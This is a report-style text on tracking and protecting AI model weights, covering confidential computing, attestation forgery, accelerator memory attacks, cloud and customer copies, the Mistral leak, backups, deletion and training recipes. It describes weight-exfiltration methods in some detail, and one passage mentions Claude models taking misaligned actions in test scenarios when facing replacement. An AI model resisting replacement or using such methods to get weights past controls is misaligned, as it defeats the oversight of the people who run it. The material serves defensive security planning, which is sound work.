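This protects the weights mainly from the company that runs the data centre. One of the lab's own engineers who controls the software inside the virtual machine can still read everything in it. Attestation can help if the approved software provides no way to log in or export files. An insider would then have to get a modified version onto the approved list, where a second employee could review it. A crash dump made by software inside the virtual machine could also contain readable weights, while one made from outside contains encrypted memory.

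### What current accelerators protect

The H100 was the first widely available accelerator with this feature, but it left the direct links between accelerators unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The same paper says the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both those links and the accelerators' memory. Jain and colleagues agree about the links, but they write that Nvidia's system controls who can read the memory and leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Until Nvidia settles the point, a lab should assume that someone who could physically read the memory would get usable weights.

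Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 processors. Traffic between racks is still outside the protected area, according to Jain and colleagues, so a model that spans several racks needs separate encryption for that traffic. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a version of the protection for frontier developers that want to run models on other companies' machines.

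Many models also run on chips from makers other than Nvidia. The newsletter writer elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing. A register should record the type of accelerator and whether confidential computing is switched on, because the same weights may be well protected in one building and exposed in another.

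The cost in speed used to be a good reason to leave the protection off. Jain and colleagues cite older measurements of 10–20%. Asad and Grunseid, who work at a confidential computing company, found much less on the B200 when they ran the same models on the same host with the protection on and off:

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Serving models, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Serving models, poorly configured or with unfavourable workloads | 30–40% |
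| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from small instructions. Each time the host sends the accelerator an instruction, the protection adds at least 12 microseconds. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, the host sent about 181 instructions and the step took 2.4 times as long. When the researchers recorded the whole step in advance, so that the host could start it with a single instruction, the step took only 4% longer.

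For the fleet serving item 0431, a 3% slowdown would lose the output of 2,400 accelerators, and a 35% slowdown would lose that of 28,000. The larger loss would probably rule out the protection, but the smaller one seems acceptable for a tier 1 model. Loading shouldn't be an obstacle either. The encrypted link carried about 10 GB per second to each accelerator, so eight links working at once could deliver the terabyte in roughly 13 seconds.

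Jain and colleagues believe that most models still run without this protection. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth among AI security priorities.

### How researchers have forged attestations

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the checks in steps 4 and 5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's memory and its circuit board and records the data passing through. The researchers built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

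The recorded data is encrypted, but the processors produce the same encrypted result whenever the same value is written to the same address. An attacker can therefore learn which encrypted results correspond to which values and recognise them later. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract the secret key that an Intel processor uses to attest to the software it is running, which let them forge attestations for any software. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, so that work they ran without any protection appeared to be protected.

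If an insider did this to a host in the lab's fleet, the key server would send the key to a machine that could save the weights anywhere, and the register would show one more ordinary loaded copy.

Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with a software update, and both Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. However, the attacker has to open the server and install the device. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which also covers a similar attack called Battering RAM, points out that this is harder in a well-guarded data centre. That security protects less against a technician whose job is to replace memory than against outsiders.

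One remedy that Chuang and colleagues describe is to send secrets only to individual processors known to be in secure places. This requires a lab to keep a list of its machines with each processor's identity and location. Confidential computing makes a good hardware inventory more necessary, because a signature shows that a chip is genuine but not who can open the machine's case.

### Reading weights from accelerator memory

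When a server switches to another model, the old weights may remain in accelerator memory until something overwrites them. In January 2024, the security researchers Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf showed that on some accelerators from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could read data left by another. Their attack, LeftoverLocals, worked because these chips didn't clear a small working area of memory between programs. On one AMD chip, a single question to a small language model left about 181 megabytes of readable data, enough to reconstruct the answer.

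The attack recovered a conversation, not model weights, and the manufacturers began to issue fixes. The attack is still a good reason for a lab to clear all accelerator memory before giving a machine to another team or returning it to a cloud provider.

Jain and colleagues studied the greater danger that somebody reads the weights while the model is running. They copied an accelerator's memory with a method called TunnelS, which uses idle capacity on the link between the accelerator and the rest of the machine. The attacker then has to work out which part of the model each piece of data belongs to. This is fairly easy with ordinary serving software, because it stores each block of weights in one continuous stretch of memory. The researchers reconstructed up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours.

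Their defence, CloakLM, scatters the weights across memory in 2 MB pages. The accelerator keeps a table of where each page is, but the attacker doesn't have it. With CloakLM in place, the researchers could not reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time. A block that size has 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, far too many to try. Shuffling took between 1.5 and 3 seconds and did not measurably slow the model's answers.

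CloakLM also fills the link with meaningless traffic, which increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. If an attacker could read all eight accelerators of a host at the same rates, copying item 0431 would take about two minutes without this defence and more than 20 with it, though the delay would help only if somebody were monitoring the system.

The shuffling may be weaker against an insider than these results suggest. The researchers' attack tried different page orders until the model worked, but each page keeps about a million 16-bit weights in their original order. Someone with an older version of the same model could probably match the scattered pages to it by similarity, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. The defence also assumes the host is trustworthy. An engineer who can log in to the host can read the table or copy the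 file from the drive. The tests used models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on accelerators much smaller than the B200.

### Copies at cloud companies

Many of the fleet's hosts may belong to another company. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, has a dedicated account for each provider. Providers can't access these accounts, so they can't see customers' prompts. According to Amazon's user guide, there is one such account in each region, and after a provider delivers its software, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of it in that account.

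This protects Amazon's customers, but it also prevents a lab from going into the account to count the copies of its own model. According to an older description of the service, quoted in the 2024 forum thread *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, providers uploaded their models to an "escrow account" from which Bedrock ran them. A lab that still listed that account as the location of its weights could overlook the newer copies. A lab's register entry for a cloud partner should give the regions, the partner's latest count of copies and the person there who is responsible for that count.

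The partner may also be a competitor. NVIDIA reports that OpenAI runs some of ChatGPT's most demanding work on Google's cloud, so the weights of OpenAI's models are on machines run by Google, which develops the rival Gemini models. Similarly, NVIDIA reports that Apple's private AI service is expanding from Apple's own data centres to Google's, on accelerators that use confidential computing.

In November 2025, a critic of Anthropic argued publicly that arrangements like these breached the company's own security policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude's weights were in many data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the policy made no exception for those companies. The critic thought that a senior executive at one of them could order an espionage team to extract the weights from a machine, though he put the chance that any of the three would think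 this worth attempting within a year at about 6%.

Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including on partners' clouds, and that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee argued that the scenario fell under the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders. The critic objected that nobody outside Anthropic would read "insider" that way, and that this reading would raise the number of excluded people from perhaps 50 or 100 to 2,000 or 3,000.

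The employee then clarified that he meant people with authorized access to the weights. The policy did promise protection against cloud staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorization. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know all the details. He also doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access, and said he would press for clearer wording.

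A third participant defended the cloud companies. He pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this design. He argued that physical access to a building does not give access to the data. The critic answered that attacks by people with unlimited access to the hardware have a long history.

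The critic's reading of the policy seems more natural, since few people would call a rival company's executive an Anthropic insider. TEE.fail also supports his general point about hardware, although it did not test Amazon's design. But the researchers attacked machines they controlled, while an espionage team would have to carry out the attack in a guarded building without anyone reporting it. The European code avoids part of the dispute because it defines insider threats by access to sensitive resources, and it includes accidental leaks and spies who have infiltrated the organisation. A register can do the same by recording how many people, whoever employs them, can log in to the machines holding each copy, and how many can physically open those machines.

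### Customers' buildings, classified sites and evaluators

Some copies are on machines that neither the lab nor a cloud company controls. Google offers Gemini for installation on customers' premises, and in April 2026 Nvidia described a preview of this service on its Blackwell accelerators. This arrangement keeps the customer's prompts on site, but it also puts Google's weights there. Physical attacks matter most here because the customer's staff can spend as long as they like with the machine.

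An AI lab may not be able to inspect its own model at a classified site. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Scientists from two other national laboratories were to share it. A classified network is well protected against outsiders, but it can't send routine status reports to a company's register. The AI lab therefore has to rely on a named custodian with the right clearance to confirm at agreed intervals that the copy is still there and that nobody has made another.

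The European code requires external evaluators to have suitable security procedures. But if they connect to a model on the lab's machines, the lab may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their permission. The lab should agree with them beforehand on what it may still log, such as file transfers and the amount of data leaving the machine. If the evaluators need a copy of the weights, the lab should record in the register an end date and who will confirm the deletion.

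### The Mistral leak

At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. It had 70 billion parameters and came in three quantized versions, the largest about 49 GB, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick. The uploader didn't say who had made it.

People who tried the model soon suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. It used Mistral's prompt format, and its answers and test scores were close to those of Mistral Medium, which the company offered only through its online service. Some took the name to be short for "Mistral quantized". None of this was proof, because someone could have trained another model on Mistral Medium's answers and got similar results.

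Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked the model. It was an old model that Mistral had made by further training Meta's Llama 2 and had given to a few customers so they could start work quickly. Mensch said the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, but did not explain how it worked or whether it had led Mistral to the customer.

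By then it was too late to recall the model. Users had already converted the files back to 16 bits per weight and begun to publish derivatives. The conversion makes a model easier to fine-tune, though it does not restore the lost precision.

The leaker worked for the customer, so checks on Mistral's own staff and machines would not have caught the copying. A register of which version each customer received could have helped afterwards. If each customer's file differed even slightly, a matching hash would have identified the source at once, unless someone had converted the file first. A watermark in the weights might survive conversion. If every customer received the same file, the register could only have listed the possible sources.

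## Backups, retention rules and proof of deletion

A lab that retires a model has to delete it from thousands of serving hosts that somebody set up to run it. But storage systems also copy files automatically to guard against broken disks, fires and mistakes, and the people who manage these copies may not know that a model is among them.

### Copies that storage systems make

Suppose an engineer saves item 0398, the 2 TB released assistant, to the lab's central storage. She sees one file, but several common features can multiply it:

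| Feature | What it does | What happens when staff delete the model |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Keeps whole copies in several buildings or regions | Every site has to delete its own copy |
| Object versioning | Keeps the old version when someone replaces or deletes a file | The file disappears from view, but staff can restore it |
| Snapshots | Record the state of a whole storage system at one moment | Every earlier snapshot still contains the model |
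| Soft deletion | Holds deleted files for a recovery period | Nothing goes until the period ends |
| Offline media | Hold copies on tapes or drives that staff then disconnect | Somebody has to fetch the tape |

If the storage system keeps three copies in each of two regions, and the backup system holds four weekly and six monthly full backups, the lab has 16 copies of the engineer's one file. Backup software that removes duplicates would store fewer. Offline tapes protect against an attacker who deletes everything on the network, but the lab's own deletion commands can't reach them. One current tape cartridge holds 18 TB and is small enough to carry in a coat pocket, so Run 12's full 14 TB training state would fit on one.

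Many large storage systems save space with erasure coding, which protects against lost disks without keeping whole copies. For example, suppose one disk holds 5, a second holds 3 and a third holds their sum, 8. If the first disk fails, the system recovers its number as 8 − 3. A realistic system might split a file into ten pieces, compute four more from them and put all 14 on different disks, so that any ten are enough to rebuild the file. A 2 TB model then takes up 2.8 TB, compared with 6 TB for three whole copies.

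No single disk holds the whole model, so a thief who takes one gets at most a tenth of it. However, erasure coding makes it harder to judge when a model is gone. If the lab destroys five of the 14 disks, the storage system can no longer rebuild the file. But the other nine may hold nine of the ten original pieces, or 90% of the weights, which anyone with those disks can read if the lab didn't encrypt the file.

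### How long deleted data lasts

Google Cloud, which rents computing and storage to other companies, commits to deleting a customer's data within about 180 days of a request. Its description of the process, last updated in May 2024, gives this timetable:

| Time since the request | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Google aims to have marked the data for deletion |
| Up to 30 days | Some services still allow recovery |
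| About two months | Active systems have usually deleted the data |
| Up to 180 days | The last backups that contain the data have expired |

Backups take longest because Google makes snapshots of whole systems every day, week and month, and waits for each to expire. In Cloud Storage, its file service, Google also deletes the encryption keys, which can make the data unreadable well before anything overwrites it. Google gives similar times in its policy on the data it collects from users, and warns that outages, bugs or failures in its procedures may cause delays.

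Google Cloud also moves customers' data between facilities automatically, within limits the customer sets, when changes in hardware, software or the network affect performance. The data may move to another building without anyone at the lab knowing, so a register entry for cloud storage should record the region and those limits.

A recovery period for deleted files can defeat a strict retention rule. If Run 12 saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and keeps only the latest three, a system with a 30-day recovery period also holds the 1,440 checkpoints that the training software deleted in the past month. These take up about 20 PB, compared with 0.04 PB for the three that staff can see in the folder. An insider who can restore deleted files therefore has a month to copy each checkpoint, rather than 90 minutes. A one-day recovery period would leave only 48 deleted checkpoints and still give staff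 time to notice most mistakes.

### Reasons to keep a model

Apart from recovering from an accident, the most practical reason to keep old weights is to repeat past tests. If a model gives someone dangerous help, investigators need the exact version that gave it. Testers who find a better way to draw out an ability may want to try that method on older models.

Courts can also require a company to keep data. A litigation hold, an instruction to preserve anything relevant to a lawsuit, overrides the usual retention rules. Preservation and deletion requirements can apply to the same files, as they did in Anthropic's dispute with authors over books it downloaded from two pirate libraries. *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from the authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, says the company agreed to destroy the original files and any copies that originated from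 them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment, with written certification. Anthropic could not destroy the files while a court order required it to keep them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

*What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes an earlier ruling in the case. The judge noted that "hundreds of engineers" could copy book files from the central library for other uses, and that engineers did make other copies. A written certificate of deletion is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of where those copies went. A lab that had to destroy a model would face the same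 difficulty with copies of its weights.

Auditors may want labs to keep far more than finished models. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn that an insider or a foreign state could secretly alter a model during training. They propose keeping snapshots of every training step, which might include the weights before and after the update, the gradients, the optimizer's state, the random seeds and the batch of training data. They acknowledge that this would probably create "major storage bottlenecks".

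At 20 seconds per step, the 90-day Run 12 would have 388,800 steps. At 14 TB each, the training states alone would take up about 5,400 PB, nearly 23 times the storage Meta had for pre-training Llama 3. Keeping them all would guard against one kind of insider, but it would help insiders who want to steal a model by giving them 388,800 stored models to choose from.

A smaller audit trail could store a full snapshot once a day and only a hash for each step in between. At 32 bytes each, all the hashes would fit in 13 megabytes. An auditor could pick a day, repeat its training from the snapshot and compare the hashes, using about 1% of the run's compute. This works only if training gives exactly the same result each time. Banerjee and Aarne point out that it normally doesn't, and call for research on making it repeatable. ByteDance's engineers already repeat a few steps this way to check new code,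 but repeating a whole day of training on thousands of accelerators would be much harder.

### The promise to preserve released models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic deploys for significant internal use, so it would probably include Model 2.

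Anthropic gives four reasons for being careful about retiring models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

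Anthropic calls preservation a "small and low-cost first step". Storing a few terabytes costs little, but the company also has to guard the weights for as long as they could do harm. Because it has promised to keep these models, it also can't end its security duties for them under the European code by deleting them.

But the promise doesn't specify how many copies of the weights to keep, so a lab in Anthropic's position can still delete nearly everything. If it served the 8-bit item 0431 to customers, it could keep the 16-bit parent, 0398, with the exact conversion settings and recreate 0431 when needed. It could not recreate 0398 from 0431, because rounding discards information.

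The lab still has to decide how many copies to keep. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year and a 0.1% chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent:

| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | About 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | About 0.3% |

The second copy cuts the chance of loss by almost 1 percentage point and adds 0.1 points to the chance of theft, so it is worth having unless theft would be at least about ten times as bad as loss. The third adds the same risk of theft but cuts the chance of loss by only 0.0099 points, so it makes sense only if loss would be at least about ten times as bad as theft. These percentages are invented, but the chance of loss will usually fall much faster than the chance of theft rises. Losses aren't fully independent, because one faulty script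 can delete every copy it can reach. The lab should therefore keep at least one copy offline, under a different administrator.

### Overwriting, destruction and deleting the key

The usual American reference on deletion is Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, revised it in September 2025, replacing a version from 2014. It has three levels, which the Chandramouli and Hibbard draft of July 2025 defines as follows:

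- **Clear** replaces the data using a device's ordinary commands, which stops simple attempts at recovery.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory but may leave the device usable.
- **Destroy** does the same and also makes the device unusable.

Overwriting a file is the most familiar way to clear it. Some organisations used to overwrite hard drives up to 39 times, but the draft advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection. Overwriting may miss part of a solid-state drive, which serving hosts commonly use, because these drives have spare capacity and spread new data around to limit wear. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage but lets the user reach only 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold about an eighth of item 0431, and no ordinary command would overwrite it.

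Many drives have a built-in erase command that also reaches the spare areas, but the lab has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. The command usually erases the whole device, which is inconvenient if the lab wants to remove only one of twenty models on a drive.

Crushing or shredding a drive may not destroy all the data on it. Google crushes or shreds drives that it can't erase. The NIST draft advises against shredding or pulverising drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because drives have become denser and harder to destroy. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says the final version gives the same advice. Google's page cites the 2014 guidelines. Because Google encrypts stored data, a readable fragment should be useless without the key. But a lab that stores unencrypted weights should melt or burn the drives that hold them.

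Deleting the encryption key is the fastest method. If the lab has encrypted a 2 TB model with a 256-bit key, destroying those 32 bytes makes every encrypted copy unreadable. The draft says this typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only practical option for cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the disks. It also works on copies the lab doesn't know about, including stolen ones, as long as the thief doesn't have the key.

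According to BitRaser, the final guidelines set a minimum strength of 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A weakness in the encryption method would be a more realistic danger, especially if old tapes stay in storage for decades.

Key deletion works only if every copy of the key is gone and nobody ever made an unencrypted copy of the data it protects. Engineers back up keys because losing the only one would mean losing the model, so a copy may remain in a backup of the key server or in escrow, where another party holds a spare. A lab can also encrypt the key with a second key and destroy the second, but this fails if an unprotected copy of the first exists. According to NIST's announcement of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the revision clarifies when a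 key managed outside the device may be acceptable.

A model that has been run cannot literally meet the condition about plaintext, because accelerators need decrypted weights. In practice, the lab has to show that plaintext was only ever in memory that it has since cleared. A crash dump would break this condition, as would a checkpoint that the training cluster wrote before encryption was on. The draft warns against relying on key deletion if sensitive data might have been on the device before encryption began.

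Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each erased device, with its serial number, the method, the tool and the person who checked the result. But they assume that an organisation already knows where its sensitive information is, and treat finding it as outside their guide's scope. They also warn that if the organisation loses track of devices earlier on, its certificates will show only that it erased particular devices, not all of them.

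### What a proof of erasure can show

A certificate depends on the honesty of whoever signs it. Computer scientists have designed tests, called proofs of secure erasure, that don't require trust in the device. A simple version has three steps:

1. The verifier, a separate trusted computer, sends the device enough random data to fill its memory.
2. The device stores the data, which leaves no room for anything else, because random data can't be compressed.
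3. The verifier asks for blocks from random positions and checks the answers.

A device that cheats by reserving a tenth of its memory for old data can answer nine out of ten requests, so its chance of passing 71 checks is 0.9⁷¹, or about 0.06%. This fits an example in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025), where 71 checks prove that a device with 8 kilobytes of memory has erased 90% of it, with at most a 0.1% chance that a cheating device passes.

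The device could also cheat by having another machine store the random data and supply the answers, which would let it keep all its old data and still pass. Most earlier tests therefore required the verifier to isolate the device, for example by jamming its signals or putting it in a metal cage. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces isolation with a time limit too short for a distant helper to answer, and proves three such tests secure. A time limit would be hard to use in a data centre, where a neighbouring server might return a block about as fast as the machine's own drive.

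Researchers developed these tests to remove malicious software from small, cheap devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues tried seven of them on three devices with between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory, and found that slow devices could take several seconds. One test could prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. Another covered all of it, but its running time grew with the square of the memory size. A 2 TB drive is about 4.5 million times as large as the biggest device they tried, so that test would be far too slow for a server. The simple version above scales better. Filling an 8 TB drive at 4 GB per second would take about 33 minutes.

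*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as filling the device's writable memory with the verifier's data. On a solid-state drive, meeting that definition would not cover the spare areas users can't write to. Bursuc and colleagues also stress that their method is not a tool for making data unrecoverable by forensic techniques.

Even a perfect deletion test covers only the device the verifier examines. If an insider had copied the model to a second drive the day before, the first drive would correctly pass the test, but the copy would still exist.

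### Deleting one retired model

Suppose the lab decides on 1 March to delete item 0420, the assistant fine-tuned for programming, which it has served on 500 hosts. No lawsuit or promise requires the lab to keep it. The central files are encrypted, and the key server's backups expire after 180 days.

| Place | Action and evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage, regional stores and their backups | The key server deletes the key and logs this | That nobody exported the key earlier |
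| Backups of the key server | They expire on 28 August, and the backup system logs this | Until then, that no administrator restores the key |
| 500 host drives | Staff run the built-in erase command and save a report for each serial number | That the command reached every part of each drive |
| Host and accelerator memory | Staff clear it and restart the machines, which log both steps | That nobody read the weights beforehand |
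| Central store of crash dumps | Staff search for the model's weights and delete any they find | That no engineer downloaded a dump |
| Two unencrypted offline tapes | Staff burn them, and two witnesses sign | That nobody copied a tape while it was in storage |
| Three broken drives returned under warranty | None, because the lab has only the shipping records | Whether they held readable weights |
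| An outside evaluator's copy | The evaluator signs a statement | That the statement is true |
| Item 0422, the stored difference between 0420 and 0398 | Staff delete it in the same way | The same points as for 0420 |
| Items 0426 and 0429, the merge and its 4-bit version | None, because customers still use 0429 | That nobody can recover 0420 from them |

The bottom two rows are easy to overlook because neither lists a copy of 0420. Anyone with 0398 could rebuild 0420 from 0422, and an insider who had the other models merged into 0426 and knew each model's share could recover 0420 almost exactly. The lab therefore can't correctly record 0420 as fully deleted while it keeps 0426, even if it has deleted every file numbered 0420. It could delete 0426 and leave only the 4-bit 0429 in service, which would make recovery much less accurate.

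The lab may never be able to account for the three warranty drives. If they held only encrypted files, deleting the key was enough, so the lab should check how those hosts stored the model at the time. If nobody knows, the entry should read "deleted, except for three drives" and list their serial numbers. The lab should keep the entry and the model's weight fingerprint indefinitely, so that staff can recognise item 0420 if a copy turns up years later.

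## Code, data and know-how that could rebuild a model

A model's recipe is the code, data, settings and know-how from which someone could train it again. Even if the lab deletes every file of item 0420, the assistant fine-tuned for programming, an engineer who still has the programming examples, the settings file and item 0398 can repeat the fine-tuning in a few days. With the much larger set of materials behind Run 12, and enough accelerators, she could rebuild the whole family without copying any weights.

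### What a recipe contains

A frontier recipe includes some parts that are models or programs themselves. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. An environment is a practice task with an automatic check, such as a broken program with tests that show whether the model has repaired it. The recipe also includes the mixture, which is the share of training text that comes from each kind of source. These are rough estimates for Run 12:

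| Part | Where it usually is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Code repository and engineers' laptops | 2 MB for 50,000 lines |
| Settings, such as the learning rate | Configuration files and experiment records | Kilobytes |
| Filtered training text | Object storage | 130 TB |
| Filters and mixture | Code repository, with small filtering models stored elsewhere | Kilobytes to a few gigabytes |
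| Order of the text | A random seed or an index file | 8 bytes to 33 GB |
| Reward models | With the lab's other models | Up to the size of a full model |
| Environments | Image stores and outside suppliers | 10 TB for 10,000 at 1 GB each |
| Logs, including those of failed runs | Experiment records | 1.6 GB for Run 12's own measurements |
| Plans and discussions | Chat, shared documents and slides | Gigabytes |
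| Unwritten knowledge | Current and former staff | No file |

The figure for text comes from a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Run 12 used 2×10²⁶ operations on a trillion weights, which gives about 33 trillion tokens of roughly four bytes each.

The text, the reward models and the environments are too big to carry off easily. Everything else in the table would fit on one memory stick, and it includes most of what the lab learned by trial and error. The text also has the best public substitutes, because anyone can download a large crawl of the web. But the filter that selects the tenth of the crawl worth keeping isn't public, and it may be only a few hundred lines long.

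Reward models and filtering models have weights, so they should have item numbers like any other model. Their harm tier is harder to judge, because a reward model may be useless for answering questions, but a thief could still use it to train another model towards the same standards.

Logs of failed runs are easy to undervalue because nobody plans to use them again. Someone with the results of the Ling team's nearly one thousand experiments could skip most of them. That might save more money than having only the final settings, because those don't show which changes would break the model.

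### Why know-how is harder to list than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on protecting weights to this problem. It defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them cheaper to train. Insights can concern pre-training, post-training or how a developer runs the finished model. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general methods that are already public, so it is narrower than a recipe. A lab that listed only its insights would leave out Run 12's 130 TB of text.

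Four properties affect how easily an insight leaks, and the mixture for Run 12 does badly on most of them:

- **Size and complexity.** The mixture is a short list of percentages, which one person could memorise.
- **Access.** Everyone who prepares data or plans training needs at least part of it.
- **Medium and location.** It is in a configuration file, but probably also in slides, chat messages and people's heads.
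- **Observability.** Outsiders would struggle to work it out from the model's answers, which is the one point in its favour.

An insight's value to a thief also depends on how well it transfers to other models and how long it stays ahead of what competitors know. RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. For example, the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

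Weights are easier to contain because they are large files that a lab can keep on a few guarded servers. RAND's second security level for weights already keeps them off laptops. Its researchers doubt that a lab could do the same for insights, since people have to discuss them to do their jobs. They list 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier report on weights. The six new ones are:

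- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights;
- learning from former employees;
- drawing information out of staff in conversation;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- planting microphones or cameras inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

Most of these would be nearly useless for taking 2 TB of weights but could be enough to take a diagram or a few lines of code.

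Twenty experts provided the ratings behind the report. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part remotely. Beforehand, participants filled in worksheets rating how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and how well various defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that were too weak or stronger than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

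The experts considered several methods feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting former employees and exposed passwords. They were most worried about human intelligence, meaning secrets obtained from people, for example through bribery or careless talk. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Most of those from the intelligence world thought these were essential, but some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth it.

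The panel had only twenty people, and their ratings are opinions about what attackers could do rather than counts of past attacks. Only one participant is listed as an expert in AI research, although the stricter measures would mainly affect researchers. But the central finding about people depends little on the ratings, because it follows from how little information many insights contain.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. In one scenario, a researcher who chooses training data wants to know how a secret, unusually efficient training method depends on the data mixture. At a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under the third of RAND's five levels, someone cleared for the method writes her a summary of how the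 data affects it and sends it through a channel that logs the transfer.

A list of storage locations is nearly complete for weights, but people can also carry an insight in their heads. The register entry for an insight should therefore also name the people who know it, including those who have left, and any AI systems that could reveal it. RAND warns that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal one team's methods to another, even if the person asking couldn't open the files. The assistant's search index is in effect another copy of the code, so the lab should list it as one.

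### The same bits, behaviour or capability

Someone with the full recipe could rebuild a model in three senses. The new file could have the same bits as the old one, so their hashes match, which is what an auditor repeating part of a run wants. The new model could have the same behaviour, answering nearly every question as the original would, which is what a company restoring a lost product wants. Or it could have the same capability, doing the same tasks about as well but often with different answers, which is usually all a thief needs.

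Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Accelerators round the numbers they add, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the total, and each training step involves an enormous number of these sums. Many programs add partial results in whatever order the processors finish them, which can vary between runs. A different chip, a different software version or the loss of some machines in a cluster may also change how the numbers are grouped. Restarts matter even more if engineers skip some data. A tiny difference in one step changes the next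 step's gradients, and after thousands of steps almost every weight may differ, even if the two models make equally good predictions.

Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the sums and the data, which usually slows training. Google did so for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) report in *PaLM* that training could restart from any checkpoint and produce identical results. This shows that exact repetition is possible for a large model on one company's own system.

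Moving to different hardware is harder. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), one machine calculated at higher precision than necessary, rounded the results and recorded how it rounded the doubtful cases. A second machine with a different type of accelerator followed that record and produced exactly the same weights. The largest model tested had 117 million parameters, less than 1/8,000 of Run 12's trillion.

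Exactly repeatable training would help auditors, but it also makes deletion harder to rely on. Suppose the lab deletes 0390, the helpful-only version, but keeps its parent 0381 and the training examples, settings and random seed. On a fully repeatable system, anyone with access to these and a modest number of accelerators can recreate the same file, with the same hash. Without repeatable training, they would get a slightly different file that is just as dangerous. The lab should therefore list the recipe for a sensitive derivative next to its weights and put both in the same tier.

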